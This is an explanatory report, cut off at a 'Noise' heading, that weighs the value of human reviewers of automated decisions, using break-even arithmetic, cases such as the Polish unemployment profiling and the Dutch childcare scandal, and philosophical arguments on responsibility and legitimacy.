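# Do Humans in the Loop of an AI System Add Value?

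## What a human in the loop does, and how to count the value

A human in the loop is a person who must act before each of an automated system's decisions takes effect. The system produces a score, a diagnosis or a recommended action, and the person approves, changes or stops it. Developers and lawmakers usually present that person as a safeguard. Technology leaders promise that there will always be humans in the loop, but Axios observed in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that who these people are and what the loop is remain unsettled. Whether they improve anything depends on what one counts as an improvement.

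Between 2014 and 2019, clerks in Polish job centres registered unemployed people and interviewed them using a computer system that turned 24 data points into one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. The system was far simpler than current AI, and gave each entry between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). But the clerks had the same role as many people who review AI systems now, because they could accept or refuse the computer's result. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they refused just under 1 result in 100. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

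That figure could mean that the scoring system was good or that the clerks weren't really checking its results. To tell which, we need to know how often the system was wrong, how often the clerks noticed, and how often they changed a correct result.

### In, on and out of the loop

The language of loops comes from three traditions, each of which gives the person a different job. In aviation and industrial process control, the person supervises a machine that largely runs itself. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces one of the earliest drawings of such a loop to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-workers. In the drawing, signals run from sensors to a controller and then to the actuators that move the machine. A longer circuit lets an operator monitor, take over or reprogram the machine.

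In debates about weapons, the human in the loop is the person who authorises force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how much human involvement they require. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop needs no human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) still uses these definitions in a legal argument about the US Department of Defense.

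In machine learning, "human in the loop" came to mean something closer to teaching: people label data or correct outputs, and developers use the corrections to train the system further. This loop is meant to improve the model, and it gives nobody the power to stop a decision about a particular patient or claimant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that all three jobs now fall on the users of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out many steps with little human direction. These users have to prevent harm and authorise consequential actions, and the clicks they make in doing so may become training data.

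The distinction works the same way outside the military. A loan officer who must sign each approval is in the loop. One who watches approvals go out and can halt them is on the loop. If nobody can intervene, the human is out of the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over" the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. It ranks approval of every case as the strongest form of control but the slowest service. It describes watching as faster but dependent on vigilance, which declines over time, and aggregate review as able to handle any volume but slow to reveal harm to individuals.

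*Principles into Practice* points out that the meaning of these labels depends on how widely one draws the loop. The Polish clerk was in the loop for each profile but outside the loop in which officials had chosen the scoring rules. Wilson and colleagues would drop the metaphor for decision systems altogether, because a control loop returns a signal to the machine it came from, whereas a benefit decision does not routinely feed back into the system that produced it. They also note that in everyday speech, people who are "kept in the loop" merely receive information. A clerk who sees a score but has no power over it is in the loop in that everyday sense, but not under the definition used here, which requires action.

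A person with that power may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without judging them independently. The two can occur separately, as when a biased reviewer studies a case closely and still sides with the machine. Human Rights Watch recognised the difference between formal and real supervision by classing a weapon as fully autonomous when its operator's supervision is very limited.

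### Three kinds of value, and the costs

The most familiar reason to keep a person in the loop is to get better outcomes on average, such as more correct diagnoses or fewer wrong refusals. This claim needs a stated comparison. A person may do better with the AI than without it (augmentation) while the pair still does worse than the AI alone. The pair shows synergy only if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

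A person may also protect against rare serious failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says effective oversight "reduces occurrence and severity of harms", and an average accuracy figure doesn't measure severity. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the tax authorities used an algorithm from 2013 to flag claims as possibly fraudulent and falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, as Amnesty International recounted in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. A civil servant had to review every flagged case by hand but received no information about why the system had given it a high score. A reviewer able to stop even a modest share of those accusations would have added value overall, even after making many small mistakes on other cases.

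A human in the loop can also add legitimacy, which means that the person affected has good reason to accept the decision as properly made, whether or not it goes their way. Legitimacy can depend on a hearing, on reasons, or on someone who will answer for the result, and having a human in the loop does not guarantee any of these. The accused Dutch parents went for years without an answer about what they had done wrong, although an official had reviewed their files. Unemployed Poles met with a clerk but had no right to challenge the computed profile or to demand human intervention. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 on the ground that parliament should have set out in statute which data the tool could use, a defect that clerks could not have fixed case by case.

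These benefits have to be weighed against wages, delay and wrong overrides (an override is a person's decision not to follow the system's recommendation). Review adds wages and delay even when it achieves nothing. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of case review in the US food-assistance programme, assumes that one flag in five is false and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown. Staff also spend time on the false flags and the failed corrections. Wrong overrides are harder to see in a budget, partly because a reviewer who changes many results looks diligent.

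### The break-even rule

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that evaluations of human review record whether the reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, needlessly changed a correct output, or passed an unclear case to someone else. Without the unclear cases, the other three outcomes give a simple account of a reviewer who sees every case.

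Let the AI err in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *h* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. Accuracy before review is 1 − e. Review adds e·h and takes away (1 − e)·f. If all errors cost the same and review is free, the reviewer helps only if

e·h > (1 − e)·f, which rearranges to e > f/(f + h).

Take a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs. These numbers are illustrative. Break-even then lies at 0.03/0.43, an error rate of about 7%. The same reviewer helps a mediocre system and harms a good one:

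| Per 100 cases | AI right in 80 | AI right in 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 8 | 2 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 2.4 | 2.85 |
| Right after review | 85.6 | 94.15 |

The reviewer is the same in each column, but the better system leaves fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil. At an error rate of 5% and f still at 3%, the reviewer would have to catch more than 57% of the errors to add value. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors adds value only if they spoil fewer than about 4 in every 1,000 correct outputs.

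*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves conditions for a person and an AI together to outperform either alone, one of which reduces to the inequality above. It also tabulates results from clinicians who gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision, so readers can calculate h and f from real decisions. In a study of colorectal lesions on video, endoscopists corrected about 42% of the AI's errors and departed from about 5.5% of its correct answers, which puts break-even at an AI error rate of about 12%. The AI erred in 27% of cases, and accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

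In another endoscopy study, which used a simulated AI to judge the risk of bleeding, clinicians corrected more of the AI's errors, about 49%, but ended up wrong in 16% of the cases where the AI was right. At those rates, review breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 25%. The actual rate was only 17%, so accuracy fell from 83% to 78%. In 649 of the 702 cases where the AI was right and the clinicians ended up wrong, they had started with a wrong answer and kept it. So f includes failures to take good advice as well as interference with it. Both figures come from a set-up in which people give an answer before seeing the AI's output, and a clerk who sees the score first may behave differently.

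The accounting is useful even when a study reports only overall accuracy. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people guided by a model that was about 90% accurate were 76% accurate. They must have rejected roughly one in seven of the model's correct judgements, or more if they corrected any of its errors.

The Polish clerks refused fewer than 1 result in 100. Since every override is either a correction or a mistake, their refusals cannot have raised accuracy by more than one percentage point. If the system had misclassified 20% of people, the clerks would have corrected fewer than one error in twenty. AlgorithmWatch mentions that decisions were sometimes adjusted to meet the unemployed person's expectations, and a count of refusals may miss some of those adjustments.

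The rule should be used cautiously as a forecast because it treats h and f as fixed, and they may change when the system does. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), reviewers caught many of the false matches made by commercial face recognition software, but stricter security settings left fewer errors, and those were harder to spot. If an upgrade cut the illustrative reviewer's catch rate from 40% to 10%, the break-even error rate would rise from 7% to 23%, and measurements made before the upgrade would give the wrong answer.

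### Unequal errors and paid review

Errors rarely cost the same, and review is never free. Let M be the average cost of the machine errors that the reviewer corrects, W the average cost of a wrong override, and r the cost of reviewing one case, delay included. Review pays if

e·h·M > (1 − e)·f·W + r.

The ratio of M to W alone can decide the matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example with language models as overseers, so its error rates are weak evidence about people, but the same arithmetic applies. When these overseers received a detailed record of how the work was produced, their misses fell from 1.4% to zero and their false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Over 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The extra information is worth having only if a miss does more than about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

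One type of error that causes a very large loss can reverse the verdict on the 95% system. Suppose the system handles 1,000 cases and makes 50 errors, of which 49 cause a loss of one unit each and one causes a loss of 100. The total loss without review is 149 units. The reviewer, still catching 40% of errors of every type, saves 59.6 units in expectation and adds 28.5 through wrong overrides at one unit each. The expected loss falls to 117.9 units, even though accuracy also falls. If review costs 0.02 units per case, the total rises to 137.9 and the reviewer is still worth keeping, but at 0.05 units per case it rises to 167.9, which is more than the loss without review.

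The reviewer's value depends largely on whether they can recognise the grave error. If review is free, catching about 9% of grave errors is enough to justify having a reviewer. If review costs 0.02 units per case, the required rate is about 29%. These rates are modest but very hard to verify, because a trial of 1,000 cases would contain only one grave error. An experiment that finds a small loss of average accuracy therefore leaves largely open how well review protects against grave errors.

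Unequal harms can also make a reviewer less valuable. With the 80% system, the reviewer corrects 80 errors per 1,000 cases but wrongly changes 24 correct outputs. If a wrong override is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a machine error, as it might be where the reviewer dismisses true alarms, the reviewer does more harm than good. In the Dutch case, the difference in harm favors having a reviewer, because wrongly clearing a claim makes the state overpay, while a family may lose its home if a false accusation stands.

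Neither inequality includes legitimacy. One could assign it a value, but people who disagree about human review often disagree about how much legitimacy is worth, as well as about the likely values of h and f. The field is divided among four views.

Defenders of human decision-makers hold that people notice what the data leave out, and that those affected by a decision deserve someone with meaningful human control over it, who can understand it, influence it and answer for it. Critics reply that human involvement makes decisions worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives evidence that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. Some suspect that the person is there to take the blame for failures often outside their control, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes as "scapegoating".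 Others treat human judgement as an expense, justified only where it adds more value than it costs, for example by letting the system decide most cases and pass selected ones to a person.

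## The case for keeping humans as decision-makers

The arguments for keeping humans in charge of decisions are partly about results and partly about what institutions owe the person affected. Evidence that machines are more accurate could refute some of the arguments about results, but not the others. Solove and Matsumi (2024) make both kinds of argument. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated decisions often rely so heavily on quantifiable data that the nature of the decision changes. But they concede that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Their case therefore supports having a person make the decision more than having a person check a machine's answer.

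### Information the system lacks

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when a person should overrule a formula. A formula based on a professor's characteristics gives a high probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The formula may be excellent, but broken legs are so rare that nobody included them as an input.

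*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, offers notation that makes the argument more exact. The machine's prediction is f(X), where X is recorded characteristics such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is facts about the case that the algorithm never receives, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. The broken-leg argument is that U is valuable. But a judge who uses U also takes in ε, and the two are hard to separate because judges read remorse largely from demeanour.

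Meehl warned that clinicians would find too many "broken legs", or exceptions to the formula. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 contain a real exception, and that the formula gets all ten wrong and the other 990 right. A reviewer who recognises nine of the ten gains nothing overall if they also imagine an exception in nine of the 990, which is fewer than one in a hundred. Meehl's example is persuasive because anyone can verify a broken leg and it almost settles the matter. Most of what an official notices in an interview is weaker evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little research on when judges' overrides improve decisions.

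Sometimes the recorded data are wrong. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check using data from the web wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one person took the trouble to look into the result. Even a perfect formula would have given the wrong result, because it would have used the same bad record.

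*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that people have a right to be considered as possible exceptions to data-driven rules. Whether a rule respects this right depends on how far it takes the individual into account, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm it may do. A prison sentence therefore requires much more individual attention than a film recommendation. The right does not always require a human, because a system could collect more information or decline to decide when its uncertainty is high.

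Defenders also point out that people and machines make different mistakes. Suppose that in yes-or-no cases a machine errs 10% of the time and a person 20%, independently of each other. Both are wrong in only 2% of cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 98% of the time. But they disagree in 26% of cases, and the machine is right in about 69% of those disagreements. If the person's view always prevails, accuracy is 80%, compared with 90% for the machine alone. To benefit from the difference in errors, a reviewer needs some sign, beyond the disagreement itself, that the machine is wrong.

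### Petrov and the unforeseen case

One sign that an automated system may be wrong is that the case lies outside what it was built for. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. His job was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

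Petrov had something like Meehl's private information, because he knew what a real attack would probably look like. He also doubted that the system was working as intended, which takes a different skill from making better predictions than the system on normal days. The designers had not foreseen those reflections, so testing the system on the cases they had foreseen would not have revealed the fault.

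Petrov's case shows that a human reviewer can catch a machine's gravest errors, but not how often reviewers do. Even if we treat it as a fair trial with one success in one attempt, the result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. And it was not a fair trial, since people tell the story because he was right. An officer inclined to doubt alarms might also have doubted a real one. No one knows whether his superiors would have launched missiles if he had reported an attack.

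Defenders of human decision-makers can argue that Petrov was able to work out what to check when the alarm came. A sceptic could object that a rule requiring confirmation from ground radar would have led to the same decision without him, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand. Petrov's ability is an advantage in situations that nobody planned for, and with millions of lives at stake, it need not succeed often to be worth having.

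### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave a reason for human control that does not depend on people being accurate. His 2004 paper *The Responsibility Gap* concerns machines that go on learning while in use. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns in use comes to act on rules that no person wrote.
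3. Neither its maker nor its operator can then fully foresee or control what it will do.
4. So for some of the harm it causes, nobody is fairly responsible.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that a war is fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because no one could fairly be held responsible for what they do. Sparrow considers a weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers did not choose the act, and they may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not decide what it attacked. The weapon cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Other objections to autonomous weapons rest on the dignity of the people killed.

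A human in the loop seems to close the gap because someone again knows what is about to happen and chooses it, though designers and deployers may be able to answer for the system without such a person. One reason is that many systems do not fit Matthias's second step. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk assessment tools now used in criminal justice rely on older statistical methods. One widely used American pretrial tool has nine factors, whose weights seem to be standard regression coefficients rounded to whole numbers. Its makers can state exactly how much each factor adds to a score. The Polish points system was just as easy to trace. Matthias's description fits AI agents much better, since they choose their own steps towards a goal.

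The third step also needs care, because a deployer who cannot foresee which decisions will be wrong may still know that about 5% of them will be. Someone can answer for the choice to impose that error rate on the public. Employers are already liable for harm that their staff do at work, and manufacturers for harm from defective products, even if they did not foresee the particular accident. Huq makes the related point that people supply reasons when they choose the training data and the outcome to predict, long before the system is used on any individual.

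Defenders can accept all of this and still object that answering for a policy differs from answering for a decision. The head of a tax authority can explain why it adopted a fraud detection system, but that does not tell a parent why the authority thinks she cheated. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture described the expectation behind this objection in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast. He said that when someone applies for a loan, the idea that a person helped make the decision is central to what it means to rely on a business.

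Liability law can therefore deal with compensation, and deployers can answer for their choice of system. The remaining gap is blame for a particular harmful act when everyone involved took reasonable care. Accidents among careful people leave the same gap, and we usually accept it. Sparrow's argument is strongest where we are least willing to accept that gap, as with killing. In ordinary administration, the more pressing problem is that a human in the loop may not close the gap. The Dutch officials who reviewed flagged childcare claims could hardly be blamed for accusations they did not control and whose grounds they had never seen. Johann Laux, a researcher on the same podcast, added that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

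### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on the grounds that a human judge could one day be a defendant and a machine could not. They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should also be open to judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft might one day stand trial under the same law. The juror can therefore think "there but for the grace of god", which makes the verdict an act of self-rule. A machine that cannot be a defendant imposes its verdict from outside, however accurate it is. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants.

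Their main example is the criminal jury. They claim that this reason explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to preserve it, but not that juries arose because of it. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that the reason would hold even if machines became "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense". They also argue that a judge who could be in the defendant's position is more able to show mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

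Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves other ends. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to their own decisions to meet those ends, but AI judges might meet them in another way. For example, if one end is to discourage judges from harshness they would never suffer themselves, a legislature could instead cap the sentences an AI judge may impose. If Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value self-rule for its own sake, this reply does not answer them, because a cap on sentences does not make a machine's verdict the judgement of fellow citizens. The disagreement is about whether judgement by one's equals matters apart from its effects, and measuring how well judges perform will not settle it.

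Even if the role-reversal argument succeeds, it does not apply to every human in the loop. It fits a jury drawn from the public and deciding on guilt, but it fits a benefits official less well, since the official may be very unlikely ever to need the benefit. It hardly applies to a doctor reading a scan, who passes no judgement on the patient. The argument also requires the person to make a judgement. A clerk who accepts nearly every profile the system computes could in principle trade places with the unemployed person being profiled, but has not exercised the judgement that role reversal is supposed to improve.

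Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it is a poor foundation for a right. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could answer that a legal system should leave room for mercy even if no defendant can demand it. But the discretion that allows mercy also allows severity and bias. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Huq reports that differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and that some studies found racial disparities grew too. He regards the guidelines as a very simple algorithm and the judges' new freedom as human review added to it. The comparison is imperfect, because greater variation could in principle reflect sentences better fitted to each offender, but Huq doubts that it did.

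### Explaining, contesting and reshaping a decision

The remaining argument concerns the person whom the decision affects. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for usually concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji argues that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" it. On this view, a sound judgement by a doctor or caseworker is not enough if the patient or claimant has no such room.

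European law comes close to recognising such a claim. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right to obtain human intervention and the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of this human review. American law has been more tentative. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that courts may not use an algorithmic risk score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

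Explaining an AI system's decision does not necessarily require a human, and the best explanation of a complex model may come from another program. A program can produce a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change for the result to be different, such as how much more income a rejected borrower would need. Researchers who study actionable recourse look for changes within the person's control, such as paying off a credit card, and exclude those that are not, such as becoming younger. Huq adds that human decision-makers are often no easier to understand than machines, since they too may be unable to say why they reached a conclusion.

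Contesting a decision is harder to automate. Someone like Taylor may only need to correct a record, which a well-designed form might allow. But a claimant may also give a reason that nobody anticipated, and someone then has to decide whether it is relevant. Reshaping a decision goes further, because it means changing what the system measures. Ji observes that AI systems often turn need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. Advice on how to get a better score will not satisfy a person who objects to that substitution. The official who reviews the case may be unable to help either, just as the Polish clerks had no say over the scoring rules. Someone who wants to change the measure needs access to the people who chose it, and assigning a reviewer to each case does not provide that.

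Some people object above all to being judged by what is true of others like them. Huq rejects this as a general complaint, because human judgement also relies on generalisations, but he takes it more seriously when the decision assigns responsibility for a past act. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith, my laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, and a friend walks past while I am out and sees that it is blue. We may both believe that it was blue, but only her belief depends on what the screen was actually showing. If it wasn't blue, something went wrong with her eyesight or the light, whereas I was just unlucky. A fraud score based only on how often similar people cheat is like my belief about the screen. If officials punish people on that basis, being honest does not protect a person from punishment, so the punishment does little to deter fraud. This is a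 good argument for requiring evidence about the individual, but it supports having a human decide only if the human looks for such evidence and the system cannot.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. He argues that every system already involves some human judgement, because people design it and choose its data. A right to a human decision therefore has content only if it means that a person reviews the system's classification of someone. Huq expects such review to add errors overall, because machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks both can do, and because reviewers change correct results as well as wrong ones.

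He also considers a narrower right, under which only people who received an unfavourable decision could appeal. He contrasts Catherine Taylor with an imagined Elizabeth Taylor, whom the system rightly refused and who appeals with a false story. The reviewer has no easy and reliable way to tell them apart, and wealth or education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved and get them wrongly raised.

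For example, suppose a system wrongly refuses housing to 50 of the 1,000 people it turns down. If 40% of those 50 appeal, and 10% of the others, the reviewer hears 20 good appeals and 95 bad ones. A reviewer who grants 80% of the good appeals and 20% of the bad ones corrects 16 errors and makes 19 new ones. The total number of errors rises by 3, as Huq fears. But if wrongly refusing someone housing does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as wrongly granting it, the appeals still do more good than harm, before counting the cost of hearing them. Wrong grants do harm too, as Huq rightly insists, because the housing could have gone to someone in need.

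He has two more objections to case-by-case review. Where the law limits a decision to a fixed list of facts, a reason outside that list cannot change the outcome. And if the system lacks a fact that matters to many people, the agency should add it to the data, because correcting cases one at a time may delay fixing the system. He also does not accept that a human hearing always respects people more than a machine decision does. A hurried official may dislike the claimant, and welfare recipients, who often face stigma, may find a machine less humiliating.

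Huq's alternative would let a person challenge the tool but would not entitle them to a correct result in their own case. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's common performance standards. The right would also cover due process, privacy and equality.

Defenders of human decision-making can question whether algorithms are as good as Huq assumes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between algorithms and human judges have produced mixed results. They also cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk. The score is the chance that the tool rates a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend or miss court as riskier than one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5, so these tools are useful but still misrank roughly three pairs in ten.

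The proposed right is also hard to claim. In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report this, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Calibration alone would not be enough, because if one person in ten reoffends, a tool that gives everyone a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Huq's standard is broader than the statistical one, but a claimant would still need evidence that agencies often do not publish.

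Individual complaints can provide such evidence. Taylor's case revealed a fault in the data as well as an injustice to her. Huq accepts that individual review may help diagnose faults across a system, and that agencies can have financial reasons to leave bad records uncorrected, but he would rather rely on audits. An audit may fix the system for later applicants, but it does not get housing for someone the system has already refused. A sensible arrangement would use audits to improve the tool and give people a quick way to correct their records.

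Both sides agree that machines should not make some decisions. Huq would not let machines decide where good data are missing, where no measurable outcome captures what matters, or where the decision has an ethical component, and he thinks many questions in civil and criminal trials have one. Solove and Matsumi would apply the ethical exception much more broadly to decisions about people. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many decisions can be treated purely as predictions.

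### What an accuracy study could refute

An accuracy study could refute the claim that officials in a particular job hold useful private information. If their overrides make results worse, then the information they get from U helps less than the noise that comes with it hurts. The study could also show whether officials' errors differ from the machine's in a way the officials can exploit. Cases like Petrov's are too rare for such a study to capture, so researchers would have to stage them to find out who notices that something is wrong.

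Other claims can be tested, but not by measuring accuracy. According to research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, people who receive a fair hearing are more willing to obey the law afterwards. Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence. Testing the claim would require following people after the decision to see how they behave.

Accuracy studies cannot refute the responsibility gap or the case for role-reversible judgement, because neither argument depends on people making fewer mistakes. Huq similarly says that his examples from existing law probably cannot refute someone who simply holds that a state is legitimate only when people take part personally in decisions about them, though he does not find that claim compelling.

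Accuracy studies can nevertheless show what is lost by keeping these commitments. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city returned to human decisions, and it found defective pipes at a far lower rate. A community may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to keep control of a decision, but in Flint this meant that defective pipes stayed in the ground. Such a loss is harder to defend where the human in the loop approves almost everything without looking, because nobody has then made the judgement for which the loss was accepted.

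## The case that human involvement makes decisions worse

Flint lost accuracy when it replaced a formula with human decisions, and critics of human involvement think this is typical. In their view, a person who can change the output of a good statistical tool will, on average, make it worse. A conscientious expert who studies every case may do more damage than a clerk who approves everything, because the expert changes more results. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, who state the position about as strongly as anyone, argue that experts should sometimes hand their caseload to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept the result.

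### Clinicians against formulas

The evidence is much older than modern AI. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. For each person, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every case.

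Psychologists call the psychiatrists' method of combining the facts informally in one's head clinical prediction, as opposed to statistical prediction, which combines them by a fixed rule. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that had compared the two. He counted one as a win for the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians.

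The clinicians in these studies often had more information than the rule used. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new college students' grades after reading their test results, personality inventories and an eight-page form, and then interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. In a 1941 study, psychiatric staff and a 30-item scale each predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The results that Grove and Meehl reproduce for each type of outcome imply that the scale was right for about 81% of patients and the staff for about 45%.

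By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl summarised the field in the journal *Science*, there were nearly 100 comparisons, and almost all had the same result. Grove and several colleagues then searched for every comparison published in English since the 1920s that dealt with health or human behaviour, and found 136. They counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. In their full report in 2000, 63 studies favoured the rule, 65 were roughly tied and 8 favoured the clinician. The average advantage of the rules was about 10%.

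The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they do not identify a field in which clinicians are reliably better. Experience and professional training made little difference. But nearly half of the studies were ties, so the literature shows that experts rarely beat a rule, not that they usually lose to one. Grove and Meehl would still choose the rule after a tie, because it generally costs less.

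These studies also compare people with rules, whereas a human in the loop starts from the rule's answer. Grove excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hard cases, since that would have been unfair to the rule. A reviewer has a similar freedom to leave most outputs alone and step in only when they feel sure. Someone who would predict less accurately than the rule on their own might therefore still be useful as a reviewer.

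One of the studies in the *Science* article tested something close to this. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked clinicians to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using profiles from a personality test. They were right 62% of the time on average, and the best clinician was right 67% of the time. A rule that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. When clinicians saw the rule's answer before giving their own, they generally improved, but none matched the rule. In the terms used earlier, this was augmentation without synergy, and each clinician would have done better by always accepting the rule's answer.

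Critics of human oversight expect this pattern to be common because of how organisations choose what to automate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that people consider using an AI system for a task when it could outperform them, and asks how they would then know when to override it. The pooled experiments later in this report test that expectation across many tasks.

### Why a consistent rule wins

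People often judge the same case differently on different occasions, while a fixed rule always gives the same answer. A parole officer may give a prior conviction great weight on Monday and less on Thursday, after meeting a sympathetic offender. If the change reflects nothing relevant, it can only add error. Crude rules do so well because they avoid this error. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even rules with non-optimal weights outperform intuition at predicting a number, such as a grade average, from other numbers. Better weights help somewhat, and the best results in Grove and Meehl's data came from weighted equations.

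People also see too many exceptions, which was Meehl's own worry about broken legs. Suppose that 70 of every 100 applicants with a certain record will succeed in a job, and that nothing in their files tells the two groups apart. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70% of the time. A recruiter who knows that 30 will fail may try to pick them out. If she predicts failure for 30 applicants and has no real ability to spot them, she will be right in

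0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

She marks the right number of applicants as failures, but the wrong ones. Her exceptions improve on the rule only if more than half of the applicants she marks do fail, because each correct exception adds one correct prediction and each mistaken one removes one. If 45% of them failed, she would be much better than chance at finding failures, since only 30% of the whole group fail, but she would still make the predictions worse.

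Grove and Meehl accept combining expert judgment with a rule in research, where clinical experience is a good source of ideas to test, but not when someone has to decide about a particular patient or prisoner. If the expert and the rule agree, the expert has added nothing to the decision, and if they disagree, the decision has to follow one or the other.

### Noise

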